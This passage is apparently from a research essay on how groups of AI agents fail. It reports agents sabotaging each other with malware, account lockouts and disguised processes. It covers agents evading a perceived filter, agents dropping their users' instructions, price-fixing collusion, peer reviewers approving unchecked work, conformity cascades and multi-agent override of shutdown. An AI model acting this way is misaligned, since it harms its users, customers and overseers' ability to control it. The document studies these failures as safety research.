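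The remedy test gives a mixed result. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps without changing how the agents were connected, but later models show that upgrading does not reliably do this. Instructions to individual agents are no more reliable. When Ying and colleagues warned the delegating agent that it would be held responsible for its sub-agent's actions, the share of harmful tasks fully carried out fell from 78% to 22% for DeepSeek but rose from 37% to 53% for GPT-5.

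Changing the team's structure may not help much either. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with different sizes, hierarchies and patterns of contact, and found that these features made little difference to the ethics gap. When requirements get lost, extracting them more accurately may matter more. Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator list the user's requirements so that a program could check the final decision against them. When they replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one, the remaining violations disappeared for the small Qwen model they tested. This suggests that those violations came from errors in extraction, a skill that engineers could test and improve in a single agent.

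The safety lead and the safety document also pass the remedy test if it is applied literally. They change what agents are told to do, and every coder could already edit the shared files. An engineer could test a safety lead alone by planting faults in a finished program and seeing whether the lead repairs them. But the fix depends on how the team divides responsibility. Telling all eight coders to take responsibility did not close the sepsis gap, while giving one of them the job closed it for most models, with no change to the other seven.

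## Agents that sabotage each other or fix prices

In the teams that dropped ethical limits, every agent worked for the same client. Agents can also have conflicting instructions or competing employers, and they may then cause damage together even if each does its own job well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which agents fought over a program, kept prices high in a market, and jammed a queue they all needed.

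### Three agents and one program

In the conflict experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a server running a Python program. It assigned each copy a different language to rewrite the program in, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model. It based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

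The three instructions were incompatible, so the agents soon began undoing one another's work. All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, though the others were only following their own ordinary instructions. The agents then protected their own versions and sabotaged the rest. They disabled one another's accounts, disguised their code as another agent's, and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

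Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it leaves out what happened before the truce. Anthropic says its Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards, but it does not report how many runs were free of sabotage.

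Some of the truces also bypassed the users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers dropped their users' instructions and accepted the result. The agent assigned Rust had privately reasoned that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to pick a favourable measure. In other successful runs, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, which is probably closer to what the users would have wanted.

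### Is this ordinary overeagerness?

An overeager agent oversteps its authority to finish a task, and it can do so alone. Anderson suggests that as training becomes more aggressive, overeagerness may turn small mistakes into surprising conflicts. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents and found a similar trait in Claude, which it calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If this trait explains the sabotage, the other agents were only obstacles, and a different kind of obstacle could have led to the same behavior.

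A suitable control would give one agent the same job while a non-agent process keeps undoing its work. Many companies run software that regularly restores a server to an approved state, so this setup is realistic. If the agent disables that software, locks out other accounts and disguises its code, the sabotage does not require a second agent.

But a restoring program doesn't attack the agent, so the agent might get past it easily and never escalate. A second version of the control should replay a rival's moves from a recorded run, regardless of what the lone agent does. If the agent escalates against the recording but not the restoring program, being attacked contributes to the escalation. If it escalates only against live opponents, the escalation depends on opponents responding to its moves. Anthropic reports neither control, and no other group appears to have published one.

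An accident partly substitutes for a control experiment. Readers of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, have pointed to a passage about agents solving mathematics problems. A fault in the set-up sometimes placed several agents in the same directory, where they shared files and usage limits. Many killed the agents they shared resources with, and some launched decoys or gave their own processes false names. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was stopping them and changed their vocabulary to evade it. Because these agents were trying to get around what they took for an automated safeguard, at least some of the behaviour does not depend on believing that there is a rival. The accident is still not a clean control, because other agents really were killing their processes.

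The cause test is therefore still inconclusive. The willingness to sabotage may well be a single-agent trait, but the clash of instructions has a different source. It stayed hidden because each agent saw only its own part, just as the pharmacy's editing agent saw the drug entry but not the customer's illness. An agent given all three instructions could see that they conflict and ask which to follow.

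Routine monitoring would give little warning of the sabotage. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's. In the conflict experiment, however, Anthropic consistently saw agents fight. The two findings are not directly comparable, because a four-hour run contains many responses, and in most everyday work nothing keeps undoing what the agent has done. For the prediction test, the lone-agent control would be far more informative than routine monitoring. Testers also have good reason to try it, because agents often find their work blocked. It might predict whether an agent turns to sabotage, but it is unknown whether it would also predict truces.

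The conflict looks more reducible to a single-agent vulnerability under the remedy test. Mythos 5 reached a truce in nearly every run under the same conditions in which older models fought to the end, so changing the model can at least stop the fighting. However, every run used three copies of one model. A conciliatory agent that meets an aggressive one might lose, and its user's work might be lost too. Engineers can also use an older remedy and let only one agent change the live program while the others submit requests. This changes the connections between agents, but it does not depend on any agent's temperament.

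### When high prices can last

In the pricing experiments, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where they all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

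Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with equal costs and identical goods should also charge the same price when they compete hard, though that price would be close to wholesale. Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were.

Economic theory explains how high prices can last without an agreement. Suppose *n* pharmacies sell the same painkiller and customers always buy the cheapest. Let *P* be the total weekly profit when all of them charge the same high price, so each earns *P*/*n*. A pharmacy that undercuts the others by a penny wins every customer and earns almost *P* that week. The others then start a permanent price war, in which every pharmacy sells at cost and makes no profit.

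Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a dollar of profit next week. Keeping the high price is worth

*P*/*n* + *δP*/*n* + *δ*²*P*/*n* + … = *P*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)),

while undercutting is worth *P*. Keeping the price is therefore at least as good if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With three sellers, *δ* must be at least 2/3 for the fixed price to hold, and with eight, at least 7/8. If three pharmacies share $600 a week and *δ* is 0.8, keeping the price is worth $200/0.2 = $1,000 to each, and undercutting is worth $600. If *δ* is 0.5, keeping the price is worth only $400, so somebody will undercut.

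*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general threshold for a market with two sellers. It is the gain from undercutting instead of colluding, divided by the difference between the profit from undercutting and the profit during a price war. In the pharmacy example, this is (*P* − *P*/*n*)/(*P* − 0), which is again 1 − 1/*n*.

Real sellers usually satisfy the condition easily. If they change prices daily and the interest rate is 5% a year, *δ* is about 0.99986, which is high enough for roughly 7,300 sellers. Impatience therefore rarely keeps prices low. It is harder for many sellers to settle on one price and to notice when somebody cuts it. The condition also shows only that high prices *can* last, since everybody selling at cost is equally stable.

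Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no seller can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the high-price equilibrium, each agent does exactly what its employer asked. It doesn't lie or follow an attacker's instructions, and its employer would lose money if it cut its price. Customers pay too much because of how the sellers' strategies interact, so inspecting each seller separately would reveal nothing to fix.

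This does not hold for the sellers with a private channel. Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to fix prices, and an agent that proposes one has done something wrong that an inspector can find in its messages. The law generally allows a seller to match a price it sees on a public board.

### How far prices rise

Economists had already shown that simpler learning programs can learn to set high prices after long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models do so quickly and without special training. Two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 rounds. They could see past prices but could not communicate. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

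Prices rose above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price if the sellers met only once. How far they rose depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to what one company owning both sellers could earn. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The latest version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

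To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It set substantially higher prices. The agents therefore seem to keep prices high partly because they expect rivals to retaliate against price cuts, as the theory says.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and they specialized in different goods instead of competing in all of them.

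The effect varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices averaged above the competitive level with the wording that stressed profit, but slightly below it with the wording about lower prices.

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers instead, using a small DeepSeek model. Two patient sellers, with *δ* set to 0.95 in their instructions, charged 22% more than the competitive price. Two sellers told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% more. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, prices were 7% above the competitive price.

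They also report that the excess falls to 3% with five sellers, but that figure is too low because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47, and the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. Solving their demand formula for each number of sellers gives the competitive prices below.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Excess | Rounds until prices settled |
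|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | never |

With five sellers, the price shown is the average of the lowest prices in the last round. A fifth seller stopped the agents from settling on a common price, as Keppo and colleagues say, but customers were still paying well above the competitive level after 1,000 rounds.

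### Does collusion reduce to a flaw in one seller?

For collusion, the cause test is whether a lone agent can inflate prices by another route. A seller with no competitors can, and the model in Keppo and colleagues' study came within 1% of the most profitable monopoly price. But that control removes the competition that was supposed to protect customers, so a better control keeps a competitor that does not cooperate. When Keppo and colleagues paired their model with an older kind of learning program that no longer adapted, the model tried to keep its price up, then lowered it as its rival undercut it. Prices ended about 2% above the competitive level. When there is a competitor, high prices therefore depend on its cooperation, which is evidence against reducing collusion to a single-agent vulnerability.

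The prediction test is more favourable to reduction. A tester can show one agent an invented price history in which a rival matches every price cut, then see whether the agent stops cutting. Economists have studied this kind of retaliation for decades, so a tester has good reason to try this. The tester could probably learn whether a seller is willing to keep prices high. The test would be less useful for predicting the prices a group settles on, since few people would have guessed that three sellers would charge more than two.

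Evidence on the remedy test is mixed. The simplest remedy is a written instruction not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave one to two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, the price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. That left hardly any profit, so the sellers were no longer doing their job. GPT-5-mini sellers told to care only about the current round charged almost the same low price without the ban, so the ban may have made the model give up on profit rather than compete normally.

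Garra found a weaker effect from a warning that the market was monitored. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the warning lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.24 when the instructions stressed profit. Deducting damages for overcharging from the sellers' profits lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller, which chose random prices around the old competitive level, lowered it to −0.37, measured against a benchmark adjusted for the new seller. Each condition had only seven runs, but the changes to the market lowered the average more than the warning did.

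*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 90 runs per condition and six pairings of models that chose quantities instead of prices. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Public rules with automatic monitoring and penalties, imposed without changing the agents themselves, cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%.

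Training may work when instructions fail. Anderson notes that Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the cartels disappeared. So a single-agent remedy can work for open price-fixing.

Replacing only one of the colluding agents may not stop the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's programming. A rule allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the channel between them could not carry a complete log. A reward favoured approval, and the pairs learned to approve anyway. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy while the reward continued. With GPT-6-Luna, the habit returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs,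 while it appeared in 2 of 15 runs when both agents were fresh. With a small Gemini model, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for fresh pairs.

Making the channel long enough for the logs did work. Agents in the established pairs then approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. No agent could obey the original rule and still approve good work, so these pairs may have been working around a bad rule rather than conspiring. But the experiment shows how a new agent can learn from its environment the habit that got its predecessor replaced.

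### Identical agents and a flooded queue

Colluding sellers coordinate too well, but the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment had no way to coordinate and all made the same bad choice. To get jobs through a system with limited capacity, they set up programs that each sent 30 requests a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes this partly to how similarly copies of one model behave. In an experiment on building a game, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents asked to write a story on any subject repeatedly used the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, so they all lost most of the benefit.

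Similarity between agents can make a rare fault far more dangerous without making it more common. Suppose a model floods the queue in one situation out of ten, and a company runs ten agents. If the agents use ten different models that fail independently, the probability that all ten flood the queue together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are copies that always react alike, it is one in ten. An average of one agent floods the queue in both cases, so a test that measures only the average failure rate cannot distinguish them.

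Anthropic does not report a control for the queue experiment. The natural control would give a single agent all the jobs and the same limited system. That agent might also send too many requests, but it would have no rivals and could put its jobs in order. By the cause test, sending too many requests is probably a single-agent flaw, while competing for capacity requires several agents.

The flood of requests should have been fairly easy to predict. A tester could run one copy 30 times in the same situation, see that it nearly always sends 30 requests a second, and multiply by the number of agents. The same test would reveal the name of the code branch. It would not reveal a bad reaction to a situation that nobody thought to try, and copies would all react that way at once.

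The queue problem also has a clear single-agent remedy. Network engineers have long programmed devices to wait after a refusal for a random time that grows with each refusal. If every agent did this, the requests would spread out, and the system could accept jobs at its normal pace. Because the agents are copies of one model, changing that model would fix them all. But an agent that keeps sending requests quickly will get ahead of those that wait, so agents with competing owners may not follow the rule. In that case, the operator of the queue has to limit how many requests each agent can send.

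Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on such practices, though it says success would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. But in its pricing experiments, a private channel helped agents agree to overcharge. Communication between agents can help or harm, depending on whether the people affected by an agreement are represented in it.

### Would it be enough to refuse or to ask?

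A defender of reduction can reply that developers could prevent these failures by training every agent to refuse collusion and to consult a human when its work conflicts with another's. This is a good answer for the fight over the program, because an agent that stops at the first sign of a competing change does no sabotage, and some agents in the experiment did eventually ask for help. But the agent has to ask somebody with authority over all three agents, since each agent's own user wanted a different language and might tell it to carry on.

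Refusing collusion would also stop the open agreements on minimum prices, but what an agent should refuse is less clear when it only watches a public board. A rule against matching prices would prevent it from matching a competitor's price cut. A rule against considering retaliation would make it ignore a fact that affects its employer's profit. If it asks its employer whether to keep a profitable price, the employer has a strong incentive to say yes.

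In a market, the repair doesn't have to reach every agent, as it does in a team that one weak reader can endanger. One seller that refuses to keep prices up can protect all the customers, because they can buy from it and the other sellers have to match its price. Garra's third seller had this effect without trying to undercut anyone. But it is hard to find a company that will volunteer, because each seller gains if its rivals are trained to compete and its own agent is not. Keppo and colleagues also point out that an outsider may be unable to check what instructions an agent has received. A regulator could require such training, but it would still have to watch prices to know whether the training had worked.

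## Groups that settle on a wrong or harmful view

Agents that share a goal can still mislead one another if they treat agreement as evidence. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs 50 agents, one for each branch. Each agent chooses whether to refer large painkiller orders to a pharmacist or approve them automatically, and can see what the others currently do. An agent that would normally refer the orders may approve them because nearly all the others do, and its choice adds to the majority that the next agent sees. The view spreads without any injected instruction to pass it on.

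If a tester can measure how one agent responds to majorities of different sizes, they may be able to calculate where the whole group will settle. The failure would then have a collective cause but be predictable from single-agent tests, so each side of the dispute would be partly right.

### Fifty agents and two opinions

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 50 copies of one model. Each agent supported one of two opinions. At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions without any reasons, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as pizza versus pasta.

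Groups built on Gemma 3 27B consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" if they started evenly divided between the two. If 45 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group ended there. But the same model settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting split, and groups built on Llama 3.1 8B had only one outcome on the gender pair, whatever the split.

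De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it holds the opposite of the opinion its members lean towards. The opinion need not be harmful or contrary to the developer's wishes. The pharmacy's agents would be misaligned in the ordinary sense too, since automatic approval could hurt customers.

### From one agent's response to the group's opinion

Let *N* be the number of agents, of which *a* support opinion A and *b* support opinion B. The group's opinion is

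*m* = (*a* − *b*)/*N*,

which runs from 1, when everyone supports A, to −1, when everyone supports B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses A fits the curve

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. The bias, *h*, is positive if the model leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. The conformity, *β*, measures how sharply the agent's choice changes with the majority. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to align with one another and with an outside field.

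If A counts as 1 and B as −1, an agent's average choice is 2*P*(*m*) − 1. The group stops drifting when this average equals its current opinion, which gives

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

If *β* is 1 or less, the equation has one solution. If *β* is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, it has three: a stable state on each side and an unstable tipping point between them. The bias is weak enough if

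|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

For the pharmacy, let A be referral and B automatic approval, with illustrative values *β* = 4 and *h* = 0.3. When its peers are evenly divided (*m* = 0), an agent refers the orders with probability ½(1 + tanh 1.2) = 0.92, so it looks well aligned. But the bias of 0.3 is below the limit of 0.54, so a second stable state exists. If 45 of the 50 branches start with automatic approval, perhaps because of an old setting, then *m* = −0.8 and the next agent refers the orders with probability ½(1 + tanh(−2)) = 0.018. The five agents that still refer soon switch, and the group settles at *m* = −0.992, where on average 0.2 of the 50 agents refer. The tipping point is at *m* = −0.41, or about 35 agents approving automatically. With fewer than that, the group would probably return to referral.

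### Tipping a group and tipping it back

De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary with 20 pairs of opinions per model, starting each group with 95% of its agents on the wrong side. The equation correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on the wrong side from those where they recovered. More than 60% of pairs fell in the danger zone for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The curve kept its shape when they varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents and when they reworded the prompt, though rewording could move a pair across the boundary.

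The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then took them away. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents turned a group of 50, and it did not turn back after they left. On the energy pair, even 225 had no lasting effect. If *z* is the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, *s* is their opinion (1 or −1), and *m* now includes them, the equation becomes

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + *z*(*s* − *m*).

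The group tips when *z* is large enough to eliminate the stable state on its original side. In the pharmacy example, an attacker would need 43 stubborn agents to turn a group that refers its orders. Once the attackers had left, eight agents that always refer would be enough to turn it back, because the other agents are biased towards referring. Some of the real groups tipped far more easily, with fewer than 10% adversarial agents.

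These groups went wrong only when they included an attacker or when most members started with a bad view. They had no reasons or facts to discuss, and the researchers switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in several models.

Agents that exchange reasons can correct a wrong majority. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents that exchanged short arguments for eight rounds. On mathematics problems, wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one. On political statements, which had no correct answer, groups often drifted to the political right.

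### Moral judgements after discussion

In *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), groups of six agents rated 90 moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some were about harming a few people for a greater good, and others about making sacrifices for strangers. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and gave a one-sentence reason each time.

For the single-agent baseline, each model rated every statement alone 12 times. It received the same prompt as in the group discussions, including the statement that it belonged to a group, so different instructions could not explain a change in ratings. The first answers in the discussions closely matched this baseline, so any shift came later, as the agents talked.

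Groups built on one model sometimes moved towards the ends of the scale. The researchers tested six models on the original statements and on reversed versions, and final answers differed significantly from the baseline in six of the 12 comparisons, with a seventh on the borderline. But most shifts were small. The effect size, where 0 means no difference, was below 0.1 in ten comparisons and 0.32 in the largest. In groups that mixed all six models, it reached 0.42 on the original statements about harm but disappeared on the reversed ones. The significance tests also treated the six agents' answers as independent, although the agents had influenced one another over four rounds.

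Models differed greatly in how openly they deferred to their peers. A model that classified the agents' stated reasons attributed 62.8% of relevant responses to peer pressure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.2% for a Gemini model. The overall share attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9% when a supervisor tried to move agents away from their first answers. However, Erisken and colleagues chose a prompt that brought most groups to a single answer, so the setup itself produced some of the agreement.

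The single agents' views were not very firm. Reversing both a statement and its answer scale should leave the score unchanged, but it shifted most models' scores on harm considerably, sometimes to the other side of neutral. The experiment shows that testing agents alone can miss a shift that happens in a group, but it is weaker evidence that groups overturn firm moral views.

### Facts that only one agent knows

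A group can also converge on the wrong answer even when its members together hold all the facts they need. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and facts that only one member knows reveal the right one. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. It ran 400 episodes per model and counted an episode as correct if most of the group voted for the better option.

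Groups built on Mythos 5 were correct about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models were correct only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the models could solve the problems.

This gap could arise because an agent never mentions its decisive fact, or because the others defer to the majority even after hearing it. Anthropic describes both problems but does not report how much each contributed.

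### Lost information or deference?

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the closest available estimate. Across 15 models and 65 hidden-profile tasks, groups scored 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. The researchers then changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
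|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent states all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Stating every fact at the start closed 92% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-4.1 and 98% for Gemini. This could be because less information was lost, or because the facts came out before there was a majority to defer to. An agent may also keep quiet because the others already agree, in which case the gap can't be divided between lost information and deference.

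A second complication is that the summaries raised Gemini's score by 54 points even though they contained only what agents had already disclosed. Many decisive facts may therefore have come up and gone unused, although the summaries may also have prompted agents to share more. GPT-4.1 gained much less, so the importance of each effect probably differs between models, and Li and colleagues' figures may not apply to Anthropic's groups. In a direct test, one agent would state the decisive fact at the start of some episodes and, in others, only after the other three had agreed. The difference in accuracy would measure how much an established majority matters once the fact is known.

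Agents can also fail to use information they have, even when they aren't deferring to anyone. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, sent an agent a complete table of 1,024 entries and asked it questions that were each about a single entry. It answered 22 of 25 correctly, and all 25 when the researchers allowed it eight times as much reasoning. They also show how exchanging conclusions can lose information even if everyone is honest. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Each correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match. They learn nothing from exchanging these estimates and would have to share the connector types to find out whether they match.

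In other kinds of work, ignored evidence may be the bigger problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 456 transcripts with communication failures. Agents ignored or barely challenged evidence or reasoning in 156 of them and shared information poorly in 29. Only one transcript involved sycophancy, so agents can neglect evidence without obvious sycophancy.

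### A collective cause that single-agent tests can detect

By the cause test, the stable wrong state does not reduce to a single-agent vulnerability. A lone agent may give the wrong answer when shown an invented majority, and De Marzo and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this as a jailbreak. But someone has to keep inventing that majority, whereas in a group the agents' own choices supply it, even after the attacker has gone. The hidden-profile failure is also collective, because one agent given all the group's facts nearly always succeeds.

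The prediction test gives a different result for the opinion groups. Since each agent sees only a list of opinions, a tester can show one agent lists with different majorities, estimate *β* and *h*, and use them to calculate the group's stable states and tipping points. The lists have to include lopsided majorities, because agents that conform to different degrees can respond identically to evenly divided peers. The table compares the pharmacy's agents with less conformist ones for which this is true.

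| Peers referring / approving | Chance of referral, *β* = 4, *h* = 0.3 | Chance of referral, *β* = 1, *h* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 92% | 92% |
| 30% / 70% | 31% | 83% |
| 10% / 90% | 2% | 69% |

A group of the first kind can remain stuck on automatic approval, while a group of the second kind returns to referral wherever it starts. A test with evenly divided peers cannot distinguish the two kinds.

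The right script also depends on which agents see each other. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, although the proportion was the same. The researchers' theory predicted how far posts spread and when they took off if it used one agent's response measured at every number of contacts. It often failed badly if it used an average over the number of contacts or the response from one large group. A response curve measured in a group where every agent sees all the others can therefore mislead a company whose agents each see only a few.

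Even the successful forecast was made under favorable conditions. The simulated agents had no memory and received exactly the same prompt as in the single-agent test, so Baumann and Starnini expected the two results to agree. Real agents remember earlier exchanges and read arguments that a tester has to anticipate. The measurement also took about two million queries per post.

Agents' memory does not by itself rule out forecasting a group's behaviour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a theory that tracks agents' memories and the probability that each kind of encounter changes them. Arguments are harder to write out in advance. El and colleagues predicted how opinions would change on new questions and in new networks, but they fitted their model to groups they had already observed. Their result shows that group behaviour can be regular,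 but not that single-agent tests are enough to forecast it.

Ordinary single-agent tests are poor predictors of how groups do on hidden profiles, because nearly every model in Anthropic's experiment scores very well when it has all the facts. A better test would give one agent a decisive fact and a scripted transcript in which three peers agree on the wrong option, then check whether the agent speaks up. A second test would have a peer reveal the fact and check whether the agent changes its vote. Neither Anthropic nor Li and colleagues report such tests, so we don't know how well the results would predict a group's score.

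### Making agents follow the majority less

In the opinion model, fixing agents individually could in principle prevent this failure. If every agent leans the right way and has a *β* of 1 or less, no group of them can get stuck on the wrong side, however large it is. But nobody has shown that training can produce such agents without making them worse at coordinating. Larger models may even be further from meeting the condition on *β*, since De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families conformed more on most pairs.

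Instructions to individual agents help with hidden profiles. Li and colleagues told each agent to share one or two relevant facts per round and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mythos 5's score suggests that a better model can also close much of the gap, though Li and colleagues found that stronger individual reasoning did not reliably make groups perform better.

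Making an agent more argumentative is a riskier fix. On three tasks, telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Agents also need to distrust some peers. In another experiment, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. An agent that believes every report will fall for the lies, but one that dismisses whatever contradicts the majority will also reject a decisive fact that only one colleague has. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one failure and worsen the other.

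Designers can instead change the discussion. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller to decide which agent spoke next and whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge to the leading answer. The controller improved accuracy on hidden-profile tasks across 12 models without retraining the agents, and groups using it sometimes beat groups in which every agent had all the facts. Because the controller monitors all the agents' beliefs at once, it is a repair to the system by the remedy test.

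## Agents that accept shutdown alone but not together

Other agents can influence whether an agent asks a human before acting, as well as which opinion it supports. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still both override their human overseer when they work side by side. This result concerns what agents choose to do, whereas Spera's counterexample concerned what they can do when they pool their capabilities. The agents in the proof are idealised reasoners that calculate their best option, not language models.

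### Why an uncertain agent asks first

The proof builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the agent off; or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what *U* is.

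Suppose the pharmacy's ordering agent is considering a bulk purchase that it thinks has an 80% chance of earning $10,000 and a 20% chance of losing $20,000. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000 on average. If the agent waits, and the manager knows how the purchase would turn out, the manager approves it only if it would make money, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000 on average. If the overseer never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting, however confident the agent is.

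Real overseers do make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. In their model, the human approves an action worth *U* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*b*)),

where *b* measures the human's irrationality. When *b* is 1, the human approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. As *b* approaches 0 the mistakes disappear, and as it grows the human's decision approaches a coin toss.

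Now let the agent's belief about *U* be a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when

|*m*| ≤ *s*²/(2*b*).

If *s* is 2 and *b* is 1, the limit is 4/2 = 2. An agent that expects the action to be worth 1 gets about 1.21 from waiting, so it waits. An agent that expects 3 acts, because the chance that the human wrongly blocks the action lowers the value of waiting to about 2.92. If *m* is below −2, the agent switches itself off without asking. An agent is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain about what the human wants and when the human is more reliable.

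### Two agents and one manager

In the two-agent version, each agent has its own action and the same three options. The agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. They share one payoff but may have different beliefs about it. Let *u*₁ be the payoff if only the first agent's action goes ahead, *u*₂ the payoff if only the second's does, and *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) the payoff if both do. The human knows these values and decides for any agent that waits, but has the same tendency to make mistakes.

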